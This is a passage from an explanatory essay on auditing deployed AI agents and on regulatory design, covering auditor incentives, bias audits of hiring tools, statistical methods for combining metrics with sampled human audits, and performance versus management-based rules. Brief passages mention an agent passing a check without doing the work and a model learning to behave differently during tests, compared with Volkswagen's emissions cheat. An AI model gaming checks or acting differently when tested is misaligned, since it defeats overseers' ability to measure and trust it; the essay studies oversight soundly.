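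Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, industrial plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
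- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies made *back-checks*, which meant taking their own readings for a random sample of audit reports.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell substantially. The plants in that group then reduced their emissions, which matters because more honest reports do little for people living nearby if the plants keep polluting.

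Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between countries with strict and lax auditors. But central payment, assigned clients and back-checks were all introduced together for auditors in the treatment group, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a smaller effect or none.

The Gujarat auditors were also measuring a result, the pollution leaving a plant, which a second team could measure again. The same method could work for trace audits, perhaps more easily, because a second auditor can read the same 100 conversations as the first, while emissions change from hour to hour. An opinion on whether a developer manages its risks well would be harder to back-check, because two honest auditors might disagree.

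Audits of hiring tools show signs of a similar problem. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, but employers may also have stopped using tools that did badly, leaving no failing report to publish. Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold, so the auditor was applying its own standard.

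Auditors can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face without payment, but still worried that a harsh report could lead to outsiders losing access. Paying METR from a central fund wouldn't have removed that worry. A legal right to see the records would help more.

### Findings that go out of date

An audit report describes a system as it was during a particular period, but customers often treat it as a description of the system they are using now. Mondaq advises companies that rely on security reports to ask when the testing took place and what has changed since.

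The risk grows quickly when small changes are common. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that the airline changes its refund agent in a way that matters. The chance that a finding still describes the agent after a year is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so most yearly audits would be out of date before the next one. The model's supplier may also make the change, without anyone at the airline having decided on it.

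New York's hiring law requires a new audit each year, but a report with a recent date can use old data. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 to a report from 2024. Some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's report. The audits lacked version numbers or other signs of whether a tool had changed substantially, so readers couldn't tell whether a different result reflected a change in the tool. Some employers and auditors also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier evidence.

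Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each report give the tool's version and the dates of its data, and that old reports stay available. An overseer could also require a new audit after certain changes, regardless of the date. The new audit needn't repeat everything, since different changes to the refund agent would affect different findings.

| Change | What the auditor should check again |
|---|---|
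| The supplier replaces the model | A fresh sample of traces, and whether the monitors still detect violations |
| The airline rewrites its refund policy | The rules that the auditor compares with the traces |
| The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers | Spending limits, and who can reverse a payment |
| Half of the human reviewers leave | Training, and the time each reviewer has per case |

For this to work, the airline needs a record of such changes. It also has to decide which changes are large enough to count, and staff who want to avoid another audit have a reason to call every change minor. An auditor can compare the change log with the software's version history to find changes the staff left out.

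### Approved steps that don't lead to good results

An accurate, independent and recent audit can still mislead if the approved process doesn't achieve its purpose. Many of the New York bias audits had this fault even though they complied with the law.

The main statistic in these audits is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, which looks acceptable. If another 20 applicants didn't give their sex, the law requires the auditor to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were.

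Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much such applicants could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s advanced, and there are x applicants of unknown group, its true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

If all 20 unknown applicants were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/120 = 37.5%, and the impact ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be about 1.08. In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix as the known ones. The published ratios often couldn't rule out discrimination, but neither figure shows that the tools discriminated.

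For tools that give applicants a score, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a much higher cutoff. If 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them come from one group and 5 from the other, the second group's interview rate is one third of the first's, and an auditor who calculates only what the law requires will miss the disparity.

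Requiring one procedure can also rule out a better one that nobody foresaw. Suppose the airline's rules require the refund agent to confirm a customer's identity by email address. Later, the airline lets customers approve refunds in its app with a fingerprint, which a thief with a stolen email account can't do. An agent that uses the app without asking for the email address would fail the audit, even though it protects customers better.

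Process audits can discourage managers from adopting better methods when a rule names a method instead of its purpose and there is no quick way to get an alternative approved. Suppose a rule requires an email check that stops 95% of 10,000 impostors a year, and an app would stop 99%. Each year's delay in switching lets through 400 more impostors. But a manager who switches before getting approval will have to explain a violation, while keeping the email check ensures a clean audit, so most managers would probably wait.

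The airline could instead define the rule by its purpose, such as confirming that the person asking holds the account, and list the email check as one accepted method. Anyone proposing another method would have to show that it worked at least as well. They could run both checks on a sample of requests, so that customers kept the old protection during the trial.

Flexible rules also have a drawback, because an auditor who finds a trace with no email check has to work out whether the agent used a better method or was careless. Ouchi's condition for controlling behaviour, that people know which steps produce good results, can help in deciding how strict a rule should be. If the steps are well understood and a mistake would be very harmful, a strict rule may be worth the occasional lost improvement. An airline that has used refund agents for only a year has much less reason to think that its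 first list of steps was the best one.

### Would better-designed audits solve these problems?

Defenders of auditing can reply that these are design faults, and that the answer is to design better audits. Gerchick and colleagues take this approach to New York's law and offer ten recommendations for future legislation. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better incentives for auditors can improve their reporting and make regulation more effective.

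The reply is strongest for auditors who depend on the company, because when the Gujarat trial changed the audit design, the reports improved and pollution fell. It also works for outdated findings, since version numbers and new audits after major changes address the cause directly, if someone will pay for them.

Better audit procedures only partly solve the problem of documents that replace practice. Surprise tests and samples chosen by the auditor should help, but a written procedure can also go unused. New York's agency, for example, had a workbook for reviewing bias audits and didn't use it.

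When a model's stated reasoning is inaccurate, a well-designed audit can limit the harm by making auditors rely more on logs and experiments. Whether the reasoning accurately describes what produced the answer depends on how developers build and train the model, not on the audit's design. OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests that newer models may leave auditors with less evidence.

The argument that better audits would fix these failures is weakest when the approved steps don't lead to good results. Lawmakers could fix some of the New York statistics fairly easily, for example by requiring auditors to use the employer's cut-off. But when nobody knows which steps work, as with a novel treatment plan or advice on which charity to fund, a better audit can only show more reliably that the system followed steps of unknown value.

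## How can metrics and audits be combined for one deployed system?

The airline can run its database check on every refund, but the check passes some bad runs. An audit can catch many of those but takes an employee's time. The airline can combine the two in several ways, each meant to catch a different fault.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Fault it is meant to catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
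| A rule check voids the score of any run that breaks a mandatory rule | A correct result that the agent reached in a forbidden way | Breaches of rules that nobody wrote down |
| An unusual metric triggers an audit | A sudden change, such as a bad update | Faults present from the start |
| Auditors read a random sample of passing runs | Common false passes | Rare violations |
| Developers turn audit findings into automatic tests | The return of a known fault | New faults |

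Cao and colleagues' gate on τ-bench scores is a rule check of this kind, though they used a language model to judge whether the rules were followed. Simple code can be better where a rule allows it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. A short program compared whether each task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. In a sample of 120 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. The program caught all 11. A small language model acting as judge passed at least 10 of them, even with the policy in its instructions. A much stronger model passed 6 without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

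The benchmark's own database check caught the same 11, so the advantage of Im's program is that it needs less information. A live service has no record of what the final database should contain, but it can often specify which kinds of request should lead to a change. The program would still pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking or skipped the identity check, so the airline also needs rules about individual steps. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

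A metric can trigger an audit. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who compare a system's overall behaviour with thresholds they set beforehand, helped by automatic warnings. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 runs a day and usually passes the database check in 90% of them. The standard error of the daily rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the airline orders an audit whenever the rate is more than three standard errors from 90%, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year, or about 20 a year if the airline applies the same rule to 20 unrelated metrics. A rise should trigger an audit as well as a fall, because the agent may have found a way to pass the check without doing the work.

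Random audits of passing runs can uncover faults that no rule covers and that don't change the metrics. Once auditors know about a fault, developers can often automate the search for it. If auditors find the agent promising next-day refunds, a program can compare the dates in the agent's messages with the refund policy, both in every later conversation and in tests of every new version before launch. The developers should first check that the program flags the bad audited runs and not the good ones. The random audits have to continue because, if developers later train the agent on this test, it may learn to phrase the promise in a way the program misses.

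### Correcting the success rate

Random audits can also correct the metric. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 refund runs pass the database check. Auditors read 300 of the runs, choosing 270 at random from the passes and 30 at random from the failures to match their shares of the total.

| Database check | All runs | Audited | Acceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9,000 | 270 | 216 | 80% |
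| Fail | 1,000 | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The auditors rejected 54 of the passes and accepted 3 of the failures. Let W be each group's share of all runs, p the share of its audited runs that were acceptable, and n the number audited. The corrected success rate is

θ = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73,

and its variance is approximately

V = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ = 0.00048 + 0.00003 = 0.00051.

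The agent's success rate is therefore about 73%, instead of the 90% measured by the database check. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √V, or about 4.4 points.

If the airline had no metric and audited runs completely at random, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/n. To reach the same precision it would need

n = 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.00051 ≈ 386

audits. The database check therefore saves 86 audits, or 22% of the work, despite being wrong about a fifth of the runs it passes.

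The margin depends on how the auditors divide their time. If they read 150 passes and 150 failures, it grows to 5.8 points, because half their effort goes to a tenth of the runs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found the same effect when they grouped a model's exam answers by how confident the model said it was. With 200 human checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each. The model's confidence was often wrong as a probability, but it was still useful for grouping because its more confident answers were usually more accurate.

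### Why a weak metric saves few audits

When auditors sample in proportion, the variance simplifies to

V = [W₁p₁(1 − p₁) + W₂p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

Sorting runs into passes and failures greatly reduces the number of audits needed only if acceptable runs are much more common among the passes. Suppose that 74% of passes and 64% of failures were acceptable. The overall success rate would still be 73%, but the airline would need about 385 audits, only about two fewer than without the metric, because a passing run would be barely more likely to be acceptable than any other run chosen at random.

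A metric saves a share of audits roughly equal to r², where r is its correlation with the auditors' verdicts. For the refund agent, r is about 0.47, so the metric saves about 22% of audits. To halve its audits, the airline would need a metric with a correlation of about 0.71. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this rule for comparing two translation systems, where r is the correlation between the differences in their scores. They point out that even a negatively correlated metric can save work, because someone who knows it tends to be wrong can correct for it.

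### Prediction-powered inference

The refund calculation is a simple case of a general method called *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the average prediction and subtracting the average error in the trusted sample:

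θ = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth).

For the refund agent, a pass counts as a prediction of 1 and a failure as 0, and the average prediction is 0.90. Among the 300 audited runs, the check wrongly passed 54 and wrongly failed 3, so its average error is (54 − 3)/300 = 0.17, and the estimate is again 0.90 − 0.17 = 0.73. The margin is slightly wider, at 4.6 points, because this version gives the metric full weight. A later version multiplies each prediction by a weight λ, and setting λ near 0.7 brings the margin back to 4.4 points.

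The method works with any source of predictions, and bad predictions only make the interval wider. But the trusted sample must be drawn at random from the same kind of cases. If the auditors read only complaints, the formula would correct the success rate using errors that are unusually common in complaints. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the basic formula already existed in survey sampling.

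The airline could use the same method to check whether the agent's messages are honest. A language model would grade all 10,000 conversations, and people would grade 300 of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for a pass-or-fail grader, the basic estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

Another approach uses the human verdicts only to measure the grader's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates these rates on a small sample and builds them into a statistical test. Choi and colleagues use them to correct the success rate itself, by rearranging the formula for grader errors. If a grader passes a share s of good outputs, a share α of bad ones and a share q of all outputs, then

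θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

Using one model to grade another often saves no human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and the grader would have saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings. On a second set of questions that included images, it would have saved none in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a grader could be right about 80% of the time by accepting every answer.

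The refund agent's database check has the same weakness. It passes 98.6% of acceptable runs but also 66.7% of unacceptable ones. Dividing by the difference, 0.32, roughly triples any uncertainty in the numerator. By Choi and colleagues' calculation, the airline would need at least 860 audits, compared with 386 if it ignored the check and 300 with the method in the table.

Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen λ avoids this problem. When the grader is useless, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human verdicts alone. But the airline has to estimate λ from the same audits, which is unreliable when there are very few of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore requires at least 15 human labels. In its simulations, tests on uncorrected grader scores found differences that didn't exist, while the corrected tests kept such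 errors at the intended rate.

### Finding rare violations

Three hundred random audits are enough to estimate a success rate near 73%, but not to find something that happens once in 1,000 runs. The chance that they include at least one such violation is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

By the rule of three, the airline would need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes many more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million random trials. It recommends learning which inputs tend to cause failures and sampling those more heavily.

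An auditor can do the same with *risk-weighted sampling*. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 refund runs paid an impostor. The airline flags 500 runs as risky, for example because the customer had just changed her email address, and 8 of the 10 violations are among them. If auditors read 150 flagged runs and 150 others, each chosen at random, they have about a 94% chance of finding at least one violation, compared with 26% if they draw 300 runs at random from all 10,000.

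The raw results would now exaggerate the problem. If the auditors found three violations, all in flagged runs, the rate in the sample would be 1%. To correct this, they divide each violation by the probability π that they would pick that run:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of (1/π) over the violations found.

They read 30% of flagged runs, so each violation they find there represents 1/0.3, or about 3.3, in the whole set. Three violations represent 10, so the estimated rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) combine this reweighting with a model's predictions and show that the best plan is to sample each case with probability proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. If every case has the same chance of selection, their formula becomes the one for prediction-powered inference.

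Every run needs some chance of being audited, because reweighting cannot account for violations in a group that nobody audits. If that chance is very small, one violation can change the estimate a lot. The auditors read only 1.6% of unflagged runs, so a single violation found there would count as 63 and raise the estimated rate from 0.1% to more than 0.7%.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that bad risk scores can make weighted sampling less accurate than ordinary random sampling. This happened when they used a poorly trained model to estimate a presidential candidate's approval from survey data. They propose mixing the two methods, with more random sampling when the scores are less reliable. If the airline mixed them equally, auditors would read about 16.5% of flagged runs and 2.3% of the rest. A violation in an unflagged run would then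 count as 44 instead of 63, but the chance of finding any violation would fall from 94% to about 77%.

### What if the auditors are wrong?

All these calculations assume that the auditors' verdicts are correct. If auditors miss a tenth of the unacceptable runs and never reject a good one, a reported 27% means that 30% were actually unacceptable, and the agent's success rate is 70%. More audits would narrow the margin of error around the estimated 73% but would not move the estimate closer to 70%.

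Double review, in which two people judge the same runs without seeing each other's verdicts, can help estimate how many unacceptable runs they miss. Suppose a second auditor rereads the 270 passing runs and finds 50 unacceptable, including 45 of the 54 that the first auditor found. If the second auditor catches the same share, 45/54, of all unacceptable runs, there are about 50 × 54/45 = 60 of them. Together the two auditors have found 59, so they probably both missed one. Using 60 instead of 54 lowers the corrected success rate from 73% to 71%.

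This assumes that every rejection was justified, but auditors often disagree about what counts as a violation. Im and a colleague independently judged whether the agent had complied with policy in each of the 120 sampled conversations, and agreed on only 65%. They met to clarify the criteria and judged them again, and agreement rose to 74%. About 63% would have been expected by chance, because both called most conversations compliant. A common measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

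κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which comes to about 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two then discussed every conversation on which they differed and wrote down a reason for each final verdict. An airline that got such a low figure should probably rewrite its rules before paying for more audits.

Two auditors may also agree because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and models, allows for this possibility. If they do share one, the calculation with 45 shared cases would underestimate how many cases they missed.

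The airline can detect shared mistakes by slipping in runs whose faults it already knows. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this with image labels, and the annotator accepted 29% of the labels known to be wrong and rejected none of the correct ones. If an auditor with the same error rates reported 27% of refund runs as unacceptable, the true figure would be 0.27/0.71, or 38%. The 29% is very uncertain because it comes from one person and 14 wrong labels. A more experienced team can also regrade a sample. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the ordinary raters' verdicts on 210 items were 91% accurate on average by the senior team's standard.

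### When is an audit worth its cost?

An audit of a particular run is worth making if

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the run contains a failure the metric missed, d is the chance that an audit would catch it, L is the loss that catching it would still prevent, and c is the cost of the audit, including any delay. If the airline can undo a mistake next week, L is nearly as large after the run as before it. If the harm is permanent, L drops to zero once the harm has happened, so the audit has to come first.

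Suppose an audit of a refund costs $5 and catches 90% of impostors, who take $400 on average. Of the 500 flagged runs, 8 went to impostors, so p is 1.6%. An audit before payment prevents an expected loss of 0.016 × 0.9 × $400 = $5.76, which is more than the $5 it costs. If the airline can recover only half the money after payment, a later audit is worth $2.88, which is less than it costs. The airline should therefore hold flagged refunds until an employee has checked them. Customers already wait 5 to 7 business days for their money, so a short hold adds little to their wait.

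The employee needs to see the full record. Im also tested automatic gates that checked each database change before the agent made it, and in some versions sent the change back for correction or stopped the conversation. The gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the gate rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity.

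Auditing an unflagged refund before payment prevents an expected loss of only about 8 cents. Auditing a sample can still pay for itself, because a fault found in one run may affect thousands of others. The 300 audits cost $1,500 and show that about 1,800 of the 9,000 passing runs were unacceptable. If each unacceptable run costs the airline $2 in complaints, a fix that prevents half of them saves $1,800 over the next 10,000 runs. If the answers to the six questions about measurement had been unfavorable, the airline would have needed to rely more on audits from the start.

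Medical triage leads to a different answer. Gaube and colleagues describe software that looks for acute bleeding in brain scans. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but a patient whose scan is wrongly marked low-priority could die before anyone reads it. Suppose one in 1,000 low-priority scans shows a bleed the software missed, a prompt second reading costs $30 and catches 90% of these bleeds, and the hospital values the harm prevented by each catch at $200,000. Each reading then prevents an average of $180 in harm, so the hospital should have a person read every low-priority scan promptly. This holds as long as the hospital values the harm at more than about $33,000.

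If there aren't enough radiologists for this, the hospital can limit how long any scan waits and have radiologists first read the scans of patients who have head injuries or take blood thinners. A senior radiologist can still audit old scans to estimate how many bleeds the software misses, and a safety officer can watch for changes in its performance. Their findings may improve the system for later patients, but they come too late to help the patients whose bleeds the software missed.

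## When should regulators set results, and when should they audit risk management?

An airline can design checks for its own refund agent, but a regulator has to write rules for hundreds of companies and knows much less about their systems than they do. It can tell them which safeguards to use, set a result for them to reach, or require them to manage the risk and show how they do it.

### Three ways to regulate the same risk

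Suppose a regulator wants to stop AI agents from paying refunds to impostors. Under *prescriptive regulation*, it would name the safeguard, such as a code that the agent must send to the customer's phone. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes such rules as fixed mandates on how firms act or design their products. Under *performance-based regulation*, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) defines it, the regulator specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. Under *management-based regulation*, the regulator requires the firm to identify its own risks, adopt procedures to control them, and document what it does, but specifies neither the result nor the method.

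| Design | Rule for refund agents | What an inspector checks | When a firm breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Send a code to the customer's phone before every refund | Whether the agent sends the codes | It skips a code, even if the customer is genuine |
| Performance-based | Pay impostors no more than once in 10,000 refunds | How many refunds went to impostors | It pays too many impostors, however good its safeguards |
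| Management-based | Analyse how impostors could get refunds, plan controls, test them and keep records | The analysis, the plan, and whether staff follow it | It has no serious plan or ignores the one it has, even if it pays no impostors |

The choice between the performance rule and the management rule partly determines who is held responsible for bad luck. An airline with excellent safeguards can break the performance rule because a clever gang targeted it, but it can comply with the management rule even after losing a lot of customers' money if its plan was reasonable.

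Hadfield and Clark would let regulators set a required result as either a number or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents. Coglianese and Crum think a binding principle that nobody can measure works more like liability after the event. The firm finds out whether it complied only when somebody rules on a particular harm.

### Are the firms alike, and can the regulator assess their outputs?

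In their 2003 article *Management-based regulation*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer proposed choosing based on whether the regulated firms are alike and whether the regulator can assess their outputs. They count effects such as pollution and illness as outputs, though effects of this kind would be called outcomes in refund examples.

| | Regulator can assess outputs | Regulator cannot assess outputs |
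|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
| **Firms differ** | Performance-based | Management-based |

Car headlights are an easy case because they resemble one another and anyone with a meter can measure their brightness. A regulator could specify the bulb or the brightness, and would probably choose whichever is cheaper to check.

Factories that make paper, steel and cement have little in common, but a regulator can put the same sensor in each chimney. It makes sense to limit emissions and let each factory decide how to meet the limit.

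Infections are hard to trace to a particular dental practice, but dental practices all sterilise similar instruments in similar machines, so the regulator can prescribe a sterilisation temperature and time.

Food factories differ, so a rule written for a cannery may be useless in a dairy, and nobody can test every meal for bacteria. The regulator can instead require each factory to work out where contamination could enter its process, control those points and keep records.

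The grid resembles Ouchi's, but Ouchi asked whether anyone knows which steps work, while Coglianese and Lazer ask whether the same steps would work for every firm. Their case for management-based regulation assumes that a firm can find out what works in its own plant even if the regulator can't. If the firm doesn't know either, requiring a plan may still be the best option, but their test gives no reason to expect the plan to succeed.

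### The case for auditing risk management

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI as a whole is like the food factories. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which help only if someone knows where the road goes. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it.

Coglianese and Crum argue, in part, that AI systems vary in design, training, use and the harm they can do. A language model might take orders in a restaurant, where mistakes do little harm. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, they point out, the consequences could be serious. A performance standard for taking orders would not cover allergies, and a regulator would have to anticipate thousands of such changes.

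Coglianese and Crum also argue that a fixed rule can work against its own purpose. Suppose a regulator bans hiring software from using any data on race. The software can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum warn that bans like this could stop a developer from finding the problem. The developer needs to know applicants' race to check whether the software treats racial groups differently.

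Under their alternative, a firm would document what its system is for and how it could fail, plan safeguards, test them, change them as it learned more, and repeat the cycle. Regulators or outside auditors would examine the records. A firm with a riskier product or a bad history might have to monitor the product more often, disclose more test results, or get the regulator to approve its plan.

Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for some AI systems. They think it would still be reasonable to make an AI-assisted braking system pass the same test as any other brakes. Brakes have a narrow function, and an inspector can measure a car's stopping distance without knowing how the software works. They also allow some prescriptive rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

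Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a dark street. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her consistently as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the human supervisor was distracted. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, but a required test of pedestrian detection in the dark might also have exposed the fault. Either approach would have required someone to think of the dangerous condition first. A reviewer would know where and when this company drives, but the company could persuade a reviewer to accept a weak plan, which it couldn't do with a standard test.

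The argument for auditing risk management is strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list, and weaker for the products that companies build from them. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards might suit a model adapted to one job, such as checking legal citations. They expect firms to drift into producing plans only for show if regulators stop paying attention, so their proposal needs both a legal duty to plan and auditors with time and expertise.

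### The case for setting results

Hadfield and Clark object that a duty to manage risk doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose two airlines both analyse impostor fraud carefully, test their controls and keep perfect records. One tolerates paying an impostor in 1 of every 1,000 refunds, and the other in 1 of every 100,000. Both could comply, even though a private company would have decided how often people lose money to impostors.

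Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit. They see the same problem when governments leave the details to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mainly of industry experts. The public can't read many of the standards without paying. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that one such body had published by summer 2022.

But they also doubt that governments can write detailed technical rules for AI. Their solution, which they call a *regulatory market*, separates the two jobs:

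1. A government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
3. Each car company must hire one of the private regulators and follow its requirements, but can switch to another.
4. The government measures the results among each private regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that falls short.

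A private regulator could write ordinary rules and inspect for compliance, or it could invent a better method, such as software that searches a company's driving data for behaviour that tends to precede crashes. Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience. The threat of losing their licences is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives more examples of results a government could set. Self-driving cars might have to crash less often than human drivers. An AI model might be barred from raising the risk that a non-state group develops a bioweapon above its level with existing tools. Hadfield argues that a government can judge performance even when it doesn't know which technology or process produces it. Hadfield and Clark also imagine the government supervising 5 or 10 private regulators instead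 of 1,000 companies.

Grouping companies would also make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose each of 100 airlines handles 5,000 refunds a year and pays an impostor once in every 10,000 refunds. A single airline would expect half a case a year, which is too few to distinguish its failure rate from one twice as high. A private regulator with all 100 airlines as clients would expect about 50 cases a year, which it could easily distinguish from 100. However, a good average across the group can hide one careless airline.

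An obvious weakness of the proposal is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the trial there changed the system. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and US aviation officials' underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also admit that a market may not work if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. This could rule out a market for regulating the most powerful models, where supervision matters most.

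The idea is also largely untested. Hadfield compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US securities brokers under government supervision. But that body has a monopoly, and the government doesn't judge it by results. Hadfield also concedes that the science of evaluating AI, including how to measure whether a model makes bioweapons more likely, still has to be developed. She hopes competition will attract the money to develop it.

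Both sides have a stake in the question. Coglianese helped develop the theory of management-based regulation. When Hadfield and Clark published their paper, Hadfield was advising OpenAI, and Clark had co-founded Anthropic.

### A hiring system that looked fair overall

Some field evidence for setting results comes from Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

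Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, comfortably above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. The figures look worse when broken down:

| Comparison | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
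| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

People aged 55 and over were missing from the data altogether, although they formed 15.6% of the city's labour force.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that regulators should focus on outcomes and accountability instead of fixed evaluation procedures. This system would have passed a test that compared only overall hiring rates for the whole period. That is a good argument against writing one calculation into law, as New York did for hiring tools. But a regulator that required only equal overall hiring rates would have missed the same disparities. Regulators have to know which results to require, and the audit found the disparities only by examining many results.

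Galdón-Clavell proposes making organisations justify their own benchmarks, evaluation methods and monitoring. This is quite close to management-based regulation, so the proposal doesn't clearly favour either setting results or auditing risk management.

The audit also shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a bad result. The gap in shortlisting could have come from the candidates' qualifications, which the data didn't include, from the platform's ranking, or from the choices of the agency's staff. TalentClue did not disclose how its matching worked, and staff kept no record of their search terms. A regulator could have established that the results were unequal without knowing whom to order to change. Better records, which a management-based rule could require, would have helped. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carries out audits of this kind and so has an interest in the case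 for more of them.

### Evidence from cars, factories and food

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of how performance rules can be gamed. US law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and the authorities checked this with a defined laboratory test. The company's software recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the limit. The fraud became public in 2015, after independent researchers used portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

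The case shows that a firm can pass a fixed, predictable test without meeting the standard behind it. It doesn't show that regulators should stop setting results, because a more realistic measurement of the same result exposed the fraud. An audit of the company's compliance plans might well have missed it, since engineers who hide software from a laboratory are unlikely to describe it in a plan. One scandal also can't show how often performance standards fail.

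AI could make this kind of evasion easier, and also harder to detect. At Volkswagen, people had to write the deceptive software, but a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. The independent researchers could get hold of the cars, whereas many AI models run only on their developers' computers. Hadfield notes that an outsider who tests a model through its public interface can't easily tell whether the developer changes it afterwards. A regulator that sets results for AI would need data from real use and the right to run unannounced tests on the version customers are using.

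The best-known evidence for management-based regulation comes from pollution control. Several US states passed laws that required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Crum cite Lori Bennear's 2007 study of these programmes as evidence that toxic pollution fell in the states that adopted them.

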